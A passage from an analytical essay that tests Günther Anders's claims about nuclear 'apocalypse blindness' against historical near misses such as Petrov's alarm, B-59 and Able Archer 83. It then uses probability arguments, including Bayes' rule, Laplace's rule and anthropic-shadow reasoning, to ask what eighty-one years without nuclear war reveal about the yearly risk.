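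The non-forecast reading is much weaker because Anders did more than describe a condition. In the same essay in which he warns against confusing "not yet" with "never", he says that the apocalypse is "technically possible and even probable". Calling an event probable is a forecast, even without a date. He also says that the threat "will come true unless we preempt it" with an unambiguous response, which is a conditional forecast like the one Jonathan Schell made two decades later. Anders compares the situation to a sleigh racing unstoppably towards an abyss.

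Other writings from the same years are similar. Mosshammer reports that Anders called the peace of the Cold War an "intermezzo" and a "preparatory phase", and that in a 1964 speech he asked people to remember the dead of the three world wars, including the one that hadn't happened. Perhaps he was repeating Noah's trick of mourning tomorrow's dead so that they would not die. But a reader in 1964 couldn't have known that. If a prophet speaks of the future as settled because that is the only way to make people listen, it is fair for them to check later whether it happened.

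So survival does bear on the claim that catastrophe is probable, though it doesn't settle the question. In the sixty-six years since Anders wrote the essay, people have not given anything like the unambiguous response he thought necessary. They have made some treaties and let the last big one lapse, and thousands of warheads are still deployed. If the threat was going to come true unless people did much more than this, we would expect it to have done so by now.

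His defenders might say that deterrence was the response. Anders could hardly have agreed, since deterrence is what his optimist relies on.

In 1982 Anders repeated his claim that the Promethean gap makes catastrophe probable. That claim needs even more support. He thought a nuclear war would begin by accident, error or misunderstanding, perhaps when a bored soldier obeyed a signal light, but a faulty signal could also mislead a soldier who was able to imagine the consequences.

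### What would count against each claim

Whether humanity lives in the time of the end is a factual question that can be investigated without waiting for a war. Research on fires, fallout and harvests could show that even an all-out nuclear war would leave a good part of humanity alive. In that case Anders would have been wrong about the condition itself, because such a war, though still the worst thing people had ever done, would not be the end he described.

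Eighty-one years without nuclear war are hardly evidence against Anders's claim that nobody grasps the danger. Better evidence against it would be that particular people understood what a nuclear war would destroy and acted differently because of it. Anders provided some himself. In 1957 he called the people who control the bomb incompetent, but according to Mosshammer, he said in the 1960s that Khrushchev had known very precisely what an atomic war would mean, and that Kennedy seemed to have grasped it too after the Cuban crisis.

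Anders used the verb *begreifen*, to grasp, of Kennedy, though he had said that presidents grasped no better than miners. He was arguing at the time that the West had done most of the provoking, which could explain his generosity to Khrushchev but not to Kennedy. If he meant what he said, he had found an exception in the presidency, where exceptions matter most. But Kennedy learned from a crisis that nearly ended in war, not from the moral stretching exercises of the imagination that Anders recommended.

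The absence of nuclear war also doesn't show whether calm behaviour is a sign of blindness. Testing that claim requires evidence of what calm people thought at the time.

No record of peace could refute the duty to stretch the imagination, just as years without a burglary don't show that it was wrong to lock the door. The duty would be undermined if people could not stretch their feelings, a possibility Anders admitted, or if stretching them made matters worse. Anders told people to have the courage to be afraid and to frighten their neighbours as themselves, but Waltz pointed out that fear of a surprise attack can push a government to strike first.

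Anders did not think that disappointment counted against this part of his view. In the "Theses", as The Brooklyn Rail quotes them, he wrote that "repeated frustration does not refute the need for repeating the effort". That is a reasonable defence of trying to prevent nuclear war, but a weaker defence of trying the same method each time, especially if it took the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to make Kennedy grasp the danger.

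## How close the near misses came to nuclear war

Neither Anders nor Sagan said when disaster would come, so decades without a nuclear war can't settle whether they were right to expect one. How close the near misses came to war is better evidence. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and placed the incidents between "not-so-close" and "very distant".

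They disagree partly about how to measure closeness. Several barriers usually stand between a faulty signal and a nuclear explosion, such as a second sensor, a sceptical officer, a rule that two people must agree, and a president. A system that stops an error at the second of five barriers is working, but one that stops it only at the last has nearly failed.

It also matters whether the barriers are independent. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If they always fail from the same fault, all three will fail together one time in ten, and the extra two add no protection. So anyone who says an incident came close to war has to show that few barriers were left or that the remaining ones would probably have failed together.

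### The false alarm of 1979, read both ways

On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because somebody had fed a test scenario into the live warning system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the same warning appeared at NORAD, the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. Kimball (2019) recounts that the flying command post known as the "doomsday plane" also took off.

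Someone who thinks the safeguards worked can point out that NORAD's officers checked the warning against a separate radar system and found no missiles. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defense officials said the next day that they had been sceptical of the alert and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders. Everything the military did that morning could be undone, since bomber crews can leave their planes and fighters can land. Before anyone could launch a missile at the Soviet Union, the president had to hear of the attack, believe it was real and give the order. In a 1980 memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the computers might occasionally mislead people, but that he saw "no chance" that anyone would do something irretrievable because of ambiguous computer information.

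Someone who thinks the safeguards nearly failed would count fewer barriers. Four command centres showed the same attack because they had the same bad data, so their agreement made the warning more convincing but no more likely to be true. Lewis and colleagues say that only the separate radar enabled NORAD to confirm that the alarm was false. The president was not a fully independent barrier either, because he would have known little more than NORAD told him. Brown's assurance covered *ambiguous* information, but the warning that morning looked like an unmistakable all-out attack. An alert that can be undone may still frighten the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter afterwards and asked what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents.

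The chance of a mistaken launch depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the radar check would have failed to expose the error one time in a hundred, and that a president would wrongly order a launch on a doubtful warning one time in a hundred. If these failures were independent, the chance of a mistaken launch would be one in ten thousand. But a false warning that had passed the radar check would no longer seem doubtful to the president. If he would then launch one time in five, the chance would be one in five hundred, which is twenty times higher.

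The first reading seems better for 1979. The superpowers were not in a crisis, the radar check worked, and the alarm apparently never reached the president. If the same error had occurred during a crisis, officers would have been more frightened, and their fear would have weakened several barriers at once.

The incident provides almost no evidence about imagination. The officers compared two sets of data, and they could have done that just as well with no idea of what a hydrogen bomb does to a city.

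NORAD had another false alarm on 3 June 1980, this time because of a faulty computer chip, and a third on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the day of the third alarm, records that the data were almost identical to those of 3 June. Officers had convened a conference call on 3 June but did not do so on 6 June, though some bomber crews still started their engines. People seem to have learned to distrust the computers, which makes a mistaken launch less likely but undermines the warning system, because they might also doubt a real warning.

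The best-known story about these alarms may not be true. In Lewis and colleagues' account, a general woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, on 3 June 1980 to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. The general rang back to correct the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was due to notify the president, the general rang a third time to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates these calls to November 1979. But officials said at the time that they had not notified top leaders, which is hard to reconcile with that date. The general's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the calls happened as Brzezinski described.

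If they did, Brzezinski's account is better evidence about imagination than anything that happened at NORAD. He later said he hadn't woken his wife because he preferred her to be asleep when the warheads fell on Washington. Anders thought a person could mourn one death at most, and Brzezinski thought of one person. But he evidently believed the city was about to be destroyed and could picture at least part of the destruction.

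### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

Stanislav Petrov's alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought five were far too few for a first strike, and the system could not find the missiles' exhaust trails. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Sunlight had probably triggered the alarm.

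The physicist Max Tegmark (2015) writes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that without people like Petrov and the submarine officer Vasily Arkhipov, "we might already have had a global nuclear war". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, thinks Petrov's alarm shows how relaxed the Soviet command was. He says the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict at once, whereas officers who lived in fear of a surprise attack would surely have challenged it.

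Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed the alarm on as genuine, his superiors could have noticed that there were only five missiles, and Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might also have concluded that it was false. According to a Soviet general they cite, such alarms were frequent, which would have been another reason for doubt. But Petrov's superiors would have depended largely on his report and had only minutes to decide, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. Miles himself says that the missile defence forces worried most about information reaching the leaders too slowly. So several barriers remained, though they were less independent than the chain of command suggests. Tegmark is right to say "might", but it would probably have taken several more mistakes to start a war.

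Petrov was working out what a real attack would look like, not what it would do, so his reasoning is little evidence about imagination. His later remark that it was a "50–50" guess is slightly better evidence. If he thought missiles were as likely as not to be coming and still reported that there were none, he presumably considered a mistaken retaliation worse than a missed warning. That is the opposite of an inhibition that shrinks as the deed grows. But he made the remark long afterwards and may have been surer at the time.

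The alarm over the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 went much further up the chain of command. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights, but to Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine. In December, Norway had told its neighbours about the planned launch. The chief of the Russian General Staff said that the notice gave no precise time, but Lewis and colleagues found that it gave a range of launch dates and the area where the rocket would come down. The notice apparently never reached the radar operators.

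Within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had one of the briefcases that Russia uses to authorise a nuclear launch. He spent several minutes on the phone with the chief of the General Staff, following the rocket's path until they could tell it would land outside Russia. Some officers had feared that a single missile might be meant to blind their radars before a larger attack.

Counting only the barriers left, this was far closer to nuclear war than Petrov's alarm, because the warning had reached Yeltsin, who could order a launch. But the Cold War was over, there was only one rocket, and it looked less dangerous with every minute of tracking. Yeltsin's judgement was a strong barrier that day but might have been a weak one in a crisis. The episode shows that he waited for better information, but not what he thought would happen if he gave the order.

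### The bomb at Goldsboro

A nuclear weapon can also explode without anyone deciding to use it. In January 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. This was the bomber McNamara had in mind when he spoke of "the slightest margin of chance". One of the bombs went through most of the steps towards an explosion as it fell, and a single switch kept it from exploding. The switch was there for that purpose, so by Pelopidas's definition, control prevented the explosion. But nobody had planned to depend on one switch. How close the bomb came to exploding is an engineering question about how likely that switch was to fail as the plane broke up.

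Even if the bomb had exploded, war would not necessarily have followed. Radar would have shown no incoming missiles, and the Air Force would soon have noticed that one of its bombers was missing. Lewis and colleagues leave weapons accidents out of their thirteen cases because they are interested in misjudgement. An accidental explosion would have killed a great many people, but it would not have ended the record of non-use in war.

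The Army's attitude to such accidents is more revealing than the accident itself. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1955 an Army office calculated an acceptable risk of an accidental explosion in the United States. It used earthquakes and other natural disasters as its standard, even though nuclear weapons are man-made. The office accepted a chance of one in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. If the second figure was also yearly, it implies a 47 percent chance of at least one such explosion over eighty years. It is hard to believe that anyone who approved this figure had pictured an atomic bomb exploding in Ohio. This supports Anders's claim that people can calculate a disaster without imagining it.

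### Cuba, 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines carrying nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. Lewis and colleagues say that each boat had three, but Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2022) indicate one. American ships hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges to make them surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would do this, but nobody told the captains. The submarines' equipment was breaking down in extreme heat, according to an earlier collection from the National Security Archive (2012).

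The famous version of events on one of them, B-59, comes from Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team. As depth charges exploded around the hull, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun. He ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board and helped talk him out of it.

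Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997, the only one he is known to have made public. He said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, added in 2012 that Savitsky had called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

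The evidence for this account is weaker than its fame suggests. Ketov was not on board, and the crew members who confirm the order did not witness the exchange in the conning tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, but he mentions neither a nuclear order nor his own part in stopping it, and he resented the press for raising the matter. The captains' report of December 1962 leaves the incident out, but this is weak evidence against it because they had good reason to hide it. A bigger problem is that the witnesses disagree about whether the submarine was under water.

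B-59 had several barriers against a nuclear launch, but they were not very independent. Three senior officers had to agree before the captain could fire the nuclear torpedo, and the torpedo officer had to receive the order and obey it. According to Ketov, though, the captains' orders allowed them to use the torpedo if they came under fire on the surface, and that seemed to be happening. The same gunfire could have convinced all three officers. A man with a signalling lamp on a staircase gave them time, but nobody had put him there as a safeguard. If Ketov's account is roughly right, B-59 came closer to nuclear use than any of the false alarms. Nobody knows whether one torpedo fired at American warships would have led to a general nuclear war.

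Savitsky seems to have thought about his own death, the enemy's and the honour of the navy, which he swore not to disgrace, but not about what would happen afterwards. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, also had torpedoes made ready. Lewis and colleagues say he did it mainly because he feared that the political officer would report any reluctance to his superiors. That makes him a very good example of what Anders meant by a person who goes along with the organisation. Yet others in the same crisis had a clear idea of what was at stake. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes Beloborodov, a Soviet commander, as saying that using the short-range weapons in Cuba would have been "the beginning of the end".

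On the same day an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles, and two American fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their usual ones. The missiles had no lock to prevent a pilot from firing them, so only his discipline could stop him. The American fighters did not meet the Soviet ones, and the U-2 glided out of Soviet airspace after running out of fuel. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a bomber, which might have pushed them to "a fateful step". Khrushchev could at least imagine how a war might start by mistake, and so could Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, who refused to disperse his bombers to other airfields because mobilisation had sometimes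 caused wars.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the odds of fighting the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*). This was one man's impression of the risk of any war, including a conventional one, though people often cite it as the risk of nuclear war in 1962. Kennedy didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes or the short-range warheads in Cuba, which would have raised his estimate, or how badly Khrushchev wanted a way out, which would have lowered it. He could also lower the odds himself by giving way. Stigler doubts that the threat was as serious as Kennedy thought.

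The estimate is better evidence of how Kennedy thought than of how great the danger was. Stigler notes that some people put the possible death toll of a nuclear exchange above 200 million. If Kennedy expected a war to go that far, a one in three chance of war meant an average of more than 65 million deaths, and he still went ahead with the confrontation. Anders would say that Kennedy could calculate the toll but couldn't feel it. But Kennedy may have thought that leaving the missiles in Cuba would be even more dangerous later.

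### Able Archer 83

For five days in November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the usual telling, Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. They had reasons to be nervous. Reagan had called their country an evil empire, the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany, and in September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

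Miles found very little alarm in East German and Czechoslovak archives. The East German military knew the script of the exercise beforehand and noted that it didn't reflect how NATO saw the international situation. East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, which had called an emergency meeting about the airliner, discussed mostly domestic matters at its two meetings after Able Archer. Soviet-bloc forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned nuclear, which they would hardly have done if their governments had feared a disguised attack.

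Miles traces most of the story back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky said he had seen a telegram about an alert at American bases, but no historian has found it. Later writers repeated his account and then cited one another. Miles also rejects Lewis and colleagues' claim that Margaret Thatcher took part in the exercise. Her engagement diary shows she was busy with other things.

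Less than a year after Miles published, the State Department released a letter that complicates his argument. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, had written it. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), he described intercepted communications showing that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) explains that the Americans would normally have responded with similar measures. Perroots advised against doing so, without knowing how far the Soviet preparations had gone. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse* quotes a presidential advisory board that in 1990 called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

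The two bodies of evidence are more compatible than their titles suggest. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but he attributes this to routine signalling and a national holiday. Preparing nuclear weapons for immediate use sounds like more than either would explain. Still, an air army can prepare for war while the Politburo doesn't expect one, and Miles has the much stronger evidence about the Politburo. Able Archer probably did not bring the world to the brink of nuclear war. The danger was that the Americans might have raised their own alert, giving Soviet commanders a real reason to worry. Even then, war would have taken several more steps.

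Perroots's restraint depended partly on ignorance. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes him admitting that, had he known what he learned later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". Better intelligence might therefore have made the situation worse, although people who count the barriers to nuclear war usually assume that information helps.

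Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, also says that nobody had worried because decision-makers found it hard to believe that the Soviets could react seriously to such a "benign" exercise. They failed to imagine another government's fear, not the destruction of cities.

### Whether good judgement counts as a barrier

Tertrais concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible, prudent and careful. Lewis and colleagues conclude that individual judgement, often in defiance of the rules, has "saved the day". These observations are nearly the same, but Tertrais treats prudence as a dependable part of the system, whereas Lewis and colleagues think it can't be relied on.

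Tertrais seems right that good sense worked as an unwritten safeguard in these near misses. Arkhipov, Petrov, Yeltsin and Macmillan were very different people in very different positions, and all chose caution. In November 1962 the head of British intelligence in Moscow received the telephone signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught the agent who was supposed to give it, and did not pass the signal on to London.

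But some of the people in charge were not cautious, and somebody else had to stop them. Savitsky is one example, and Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, may be another. According to a witness whom Lewis and colleagues cite, Dayan proposed during the 1973 war that Israel prepare a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. In 1999 Pakistani planners sent troops into the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir because they assumed their new nuclear weapons would let them act more boldly. Waltz had expected such weapons to make states more careful. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, later said he had learned from President Clinton that the Pakistani army had moved nuclear warheads during the fighting. A prime minister who doesn't know where the warheads are can do little to prevent their use, though Sharif did withdraw his forces after Clinton pressed him.

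Anders claimed that inhibitions shrink as deeds grow. That seems wrong about most of the people who had to make the final decision in these incidents, since they hesitated, checked again or refused. It fits the people further from that decision much better. Neither the Army office that accepted a one in 125 risk of an atomic explosion nor the officials in Moscow who sent nuclear torpedoes to sea without telling the captains about the practice depth charges had to press anything.

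## What eighty-one years without nuclear war show about its probability

A near miss shows how a nuclear war might have started, but not how often the world should have expected one. The years without nuclear war are also evidence about how often to expect one. If nuclear war had been very likely every year, it would almost certainly have happened by now. Simple arithmetic shows how high an estimate of the yearly risk has to be before eighty-one years without nuclear war are strong evidence against it.

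### The chance of eighty-one quiet years

Let p be the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, and assume for now that p never changes. The chance that no state does so that year is then 1 − p. If the years are also independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't affect the others, the chance that none does in two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and in eighty-one years it is (1 − p)^81.

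| Yearly risk of nuclear use in war | Chance of 81 years without it | How many times likelier those 81 years are at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.7 |
| 3% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 |

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 5 percent a year, because the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only about one in 64. They are much weaker evidence against a risk of 1 percent a year, at which the chance would have been about 44 percent. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now be only about 68 percent confident of the lower figure. Yet 1 percent a year is not a small risk, since at that rate nuclear war becomes more likely than not after sixty-nine years.

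Anders called another Hiroshima probable but gave no date. If he meant that it was more likely than not within ten years, his claim implied a yearly risk of about 6.7 percent, which leaves about a one in 270 chance of getting through eighty-one years without nuclear war. If he meant within seventy years, roughly a lifetime, a yearly risk of 1 percent would have been enough, and the record barely counts against his claim. His words fit either reading, though the urgency of his writing suggests something nearer ten years.

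Statisticians often summarise a record like this with an upper bound. At a risk of 3.6 percent a year, the chance of eighty-one years without nuclear war is 5 percent, so the usual 95 percent test rejects any higher risk. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the real risk is below 3.6 percent, because the calculation leaves out how plausible each level of risk was to begin with.

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every annual probability of nuclear war from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After n years without nuclear war, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is now 1/83, or 1.2 percent. Much of that result comes from the starting assumption, which would have put the chance of another nuclear attack within a year at 50 percent in August 1945. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior,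 gives about 0.6 percent. Both figures leave out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If we count 1945 as a year with a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives 2.4 percent, though an attack on a country that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons is a doubtful guide to what nuclear states will do to each other.

The record of eighty-one years without nuclear war rules out the highest yearly risks fairly well, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year.

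### Where constant risk and independent years fail

The risk wasn't constant. Suppose it was 0.5 percent in each of eighty years and one in three in 1962, the lower end of Kennedy's estimate for any war with the Soviet Union. The chance of getting through all eighty-one years without nuclear war is then about 45 percent, almost exactly the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. The record therefore doesn't favor either history, but the difference matters for next year. A steady risk would be 1 percent whatever happens, whereas a risk concentrated in crises would be fairly low unless a crisis occurred, and then very high.

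When the yearly risks of nuclear war are small, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period depends almost entirely on their sum. The 95 percent test caps that sum at about three, but it can't show how the risk was spread over the years.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman assumes a constant risk because nobody knows when the next crisis will come, even though he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. That assumption is sensible for estimating the danger over a lifetime, but not when a crisis is already visible. Hellman accepted this after Russia invaded Ukraine, writing in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* in October 2022 that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and was now playing it once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that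 is a jump from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent. Even at 17 percent, the chance of getting through four years would be 48 percent, so a few years of war in Ukraine without nuclear use are weak evidence against his estimate.

The years aren't independent either. Quiet years may have made later ones safer, if Schelling was right that each year of non-use strengthened the habit, or more dangerous, if people grow careless when nothing happens. A badly designed warning system also stays in service for years, so the same fault can add to the risk in each of those years.

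Eighty-one years may therefore provide much less evidence than eighty-one separate trials would. If nearly all the danger comes in severe crises, we should count crises rather than years. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been five as dangerous as the one in 1962. By the same 95 percent test, surviving all five would rule out only a risk above 45 percent per crisis. The record would still be consistent with a one in four chance of nuclear war in each crisis.

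The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Only one country had nuclear weapons for the first four of these years. Nine do now, and no treaty limits the two largest arsenals. Better locks on the weapons and the end of the Cold War may roughly offset these changes, but we can't determine that from the number of years without nuclear war.

### What survival says about blindness

The argument so far has been about yearly risk, whereas apocalypse blindness is a claim about people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, connects the two. Under this rule, the odds between two hypotheses change in proportion to how probable each made what happened. To apply it, we need the probability of eighty-one years without nuclear war if people understood the danger, and the probability if they were blind to it.

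Nobody has measured either, so the following inputs are invented. Suppose that a society which understands the danger has an 80 percent chance of facing a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and otherwise faces 2 percent. A blind society has only a 40 percent chance of the lower risk. Taking the survival chances from the table:

- Understanding: 0.8 × 92.2% + 0.2 × 19.5% = 77.7%
- Blindness: 0.4 × 92.2% + 0.6 × 19.5% = 48.6%

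Surviving eighty-one years without nuclear war was only about 1.6 times as likely if people understood the danger as if they didn't. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 62 percent confident that people understood it. Someone who began fairly sure that Anders was right should now be somewhat less sure, but could still think he was right.

Different inputs would give a different answer, but survival would still be evidence about understanding only because it is evidence about the risk. With these inputs, the lower yearly risk of 0.1 percent is twice as likely in a society that understands as in one that does not. Even learning for certain that the risk had been that low would therefore favour understanding by only 2 to 1. Someone who started at even odds could not become more than 67 percent confident that society understands, even after another thousand years without nuclear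 war.

The same calculation gives more support to Mueller, who thinks the danger was never large. With these inputs, the probability that the yearly risk was the lower one rises from 60 percent before considering the record to 88 percent afterwards. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are therefore much better evidence that the yearly risk was low than that anyone grasped what the bomb would do. If Mueller is right that the great powers had no wish to fight anyway, blind societies would have been about as safe as others, and survival would not be evidence for or against blindness.

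The record is evidence against the claim that apocalypse blindness is very dangerous. If the annual risk of nuclear war were a constant 5 percent in blind societies and 0.1 percent in societies that understood the danger, eighty-one years without nuclear war would be 59 times as likely in the societies that understood. A defender of Anders can reply that blindness raises the risk only modestly, perhaps to 1 percent a year. But blindness would then be a smaller problem than the one Anders described, and his diagnosis would lose much of what made it frightening.

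### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection to these calculations is that if a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count the years. Survivors will always find that they survived, however dangerous the past was, so perhaps their years without nuclear war prove nothing. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the problem for cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). One such disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such disasters are rare, because observers are "by definition in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction". Our being alive doesn't seem to rule out that a typical region of space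 is sterilised every 10,000 years and that our planet has been extraordinarily lucky.

They then looked for evidence that would not be biased by the fact that we survived. If such disasters were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise early in the history of the universe, before their region was hit. Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this that a habitable planet suffers at most about one such disaster every billion years.

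In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković quantifies the bias with a model in which a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of a thousand planets facing these odds, 500 would escape the catastrophe. The other 500 would be hit, and people would survive on 50 of them. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or one in eleven, would have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance was one in two, so the survivors' history understates it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving a catastrophe falls towards zero.

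Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), where the shadow is the set of histories that nobody could look back on. They conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, citing asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars as examples.

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a known risk and works out how many catastrophes survivors will find in their past. We know our past and want to estimate the risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that two effects then cancel out. Survivors should expect to see fewer catastrophes than the true risk would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. The frequency they observe is therefore a fair guide to the true one, provided the record is long enough.

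Suppose, for example, that half of a thousand worlds face a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, the other half face a 5 percent risk, and any nuclear war kills everyone. After eighty-one years, people survive in about 461 of the safer worlds and about eight of the more dangerous ones. Every survivor sees a history without nuclear war, because a war would have left no one to see it. But about 98 percent of the surviving worlds are the safer kind, so a survivor who guesses that his world is one of them will usually be right.

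Thomas thinks it is misleading to compare us, as defenders of the anthropic shadow tend to, to a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes. The fisherman catches only big fish, which tells him nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But the holes in an ordinary net don't depend on what lives in the pond, whereas our being here depends partly on how dangerous the past was. In Thomas's example, Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the history of Earth, where Jack lives. She could have found that everyone on Earth was dead, so when she finds people alive, she reasonably concludes that Earth is fairly safe. Jack knows everything she knows, plus the fact that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should lead him to think Earth is more dangerous than she does.

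One way to resist this draws on Garisto (2020), *How to Select Observers*, which shows that answers to puzzles about observers can depend on how we suppose someone came to be the observer. Imagine a full prison with one block of two cells and one block of six. You wake up in a cell with the number 2 on the door. If you were equally likely to be any of the eight prisoners, you are equally likely to be in either block, since each has one cell with that number. But if someone chose a block at random and then a prisoner inside it, you are three times as likely to be in the small block as in the large one. Garisto writes mainly about the doomsday argument, a related attempt to predict extinction from our place in history, and he finds that it works only on assumptions he considers somewhat unreasonable. Thomas admits that his own assumption, that people should go on trusting ordinary chances once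 they know who they are, will be controversial. But we use it for coins and car crashes, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to drop it for nuclear war.

The effect barely applies to most nuclear wars, because they would leave survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound doesn't cover nuclear annihilation, or natural disasters that don't permanently sterilise a planet. Ćirković's formula also gives a much smaller bias when people usually survive. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in eighty-one years is about 56 percent. If nine in ten such wars left people able to study the past, survivors' histories would understate that chance by a factor of only 1.05. The factor would be 1.4 if half did, and would reach five only if nine in ten left nobody able to do so.

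The record also covers any use of a nuclear weapon in war. If Truman had dropped a few bombs in Korea, historians would now be writing about it, as they do about Hiroshima. No one would be left to observe a war that ended humanity, but this selection effect could hardly hide every smaller nuclear war.

A past nuclear war would appear in our historical record as long as it left people to look back on it, even if they were not the people alive today. Even a small nuclear war in 1962 would probably have prevented most people now alive from being born, since their parents would have met other people or no one. But the Second World War also changed who was born almost everywhere, and it is easy to find in the record.

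So Anders's defenders can't use selection effects to dismiss the years without nuclear war as evidence unless they show both that Thomas is wrong and that nearly any nuclear war since 1945 would have killed everyone.

### Estimates that count the steps towards war

A run of years without nuclear war is weak evidence about risks near 1 percent, so analysts look for evidence in events that went part of the way to war. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. We learn little about the coin from sixty-six tails in a row, his count from 1955 to 2021, but we learn more if it sometimes teetered on its edge before it fell.

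His model for this is the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. That month a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde tyres had already been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of the successive steps could have seen the danger before anyone died.

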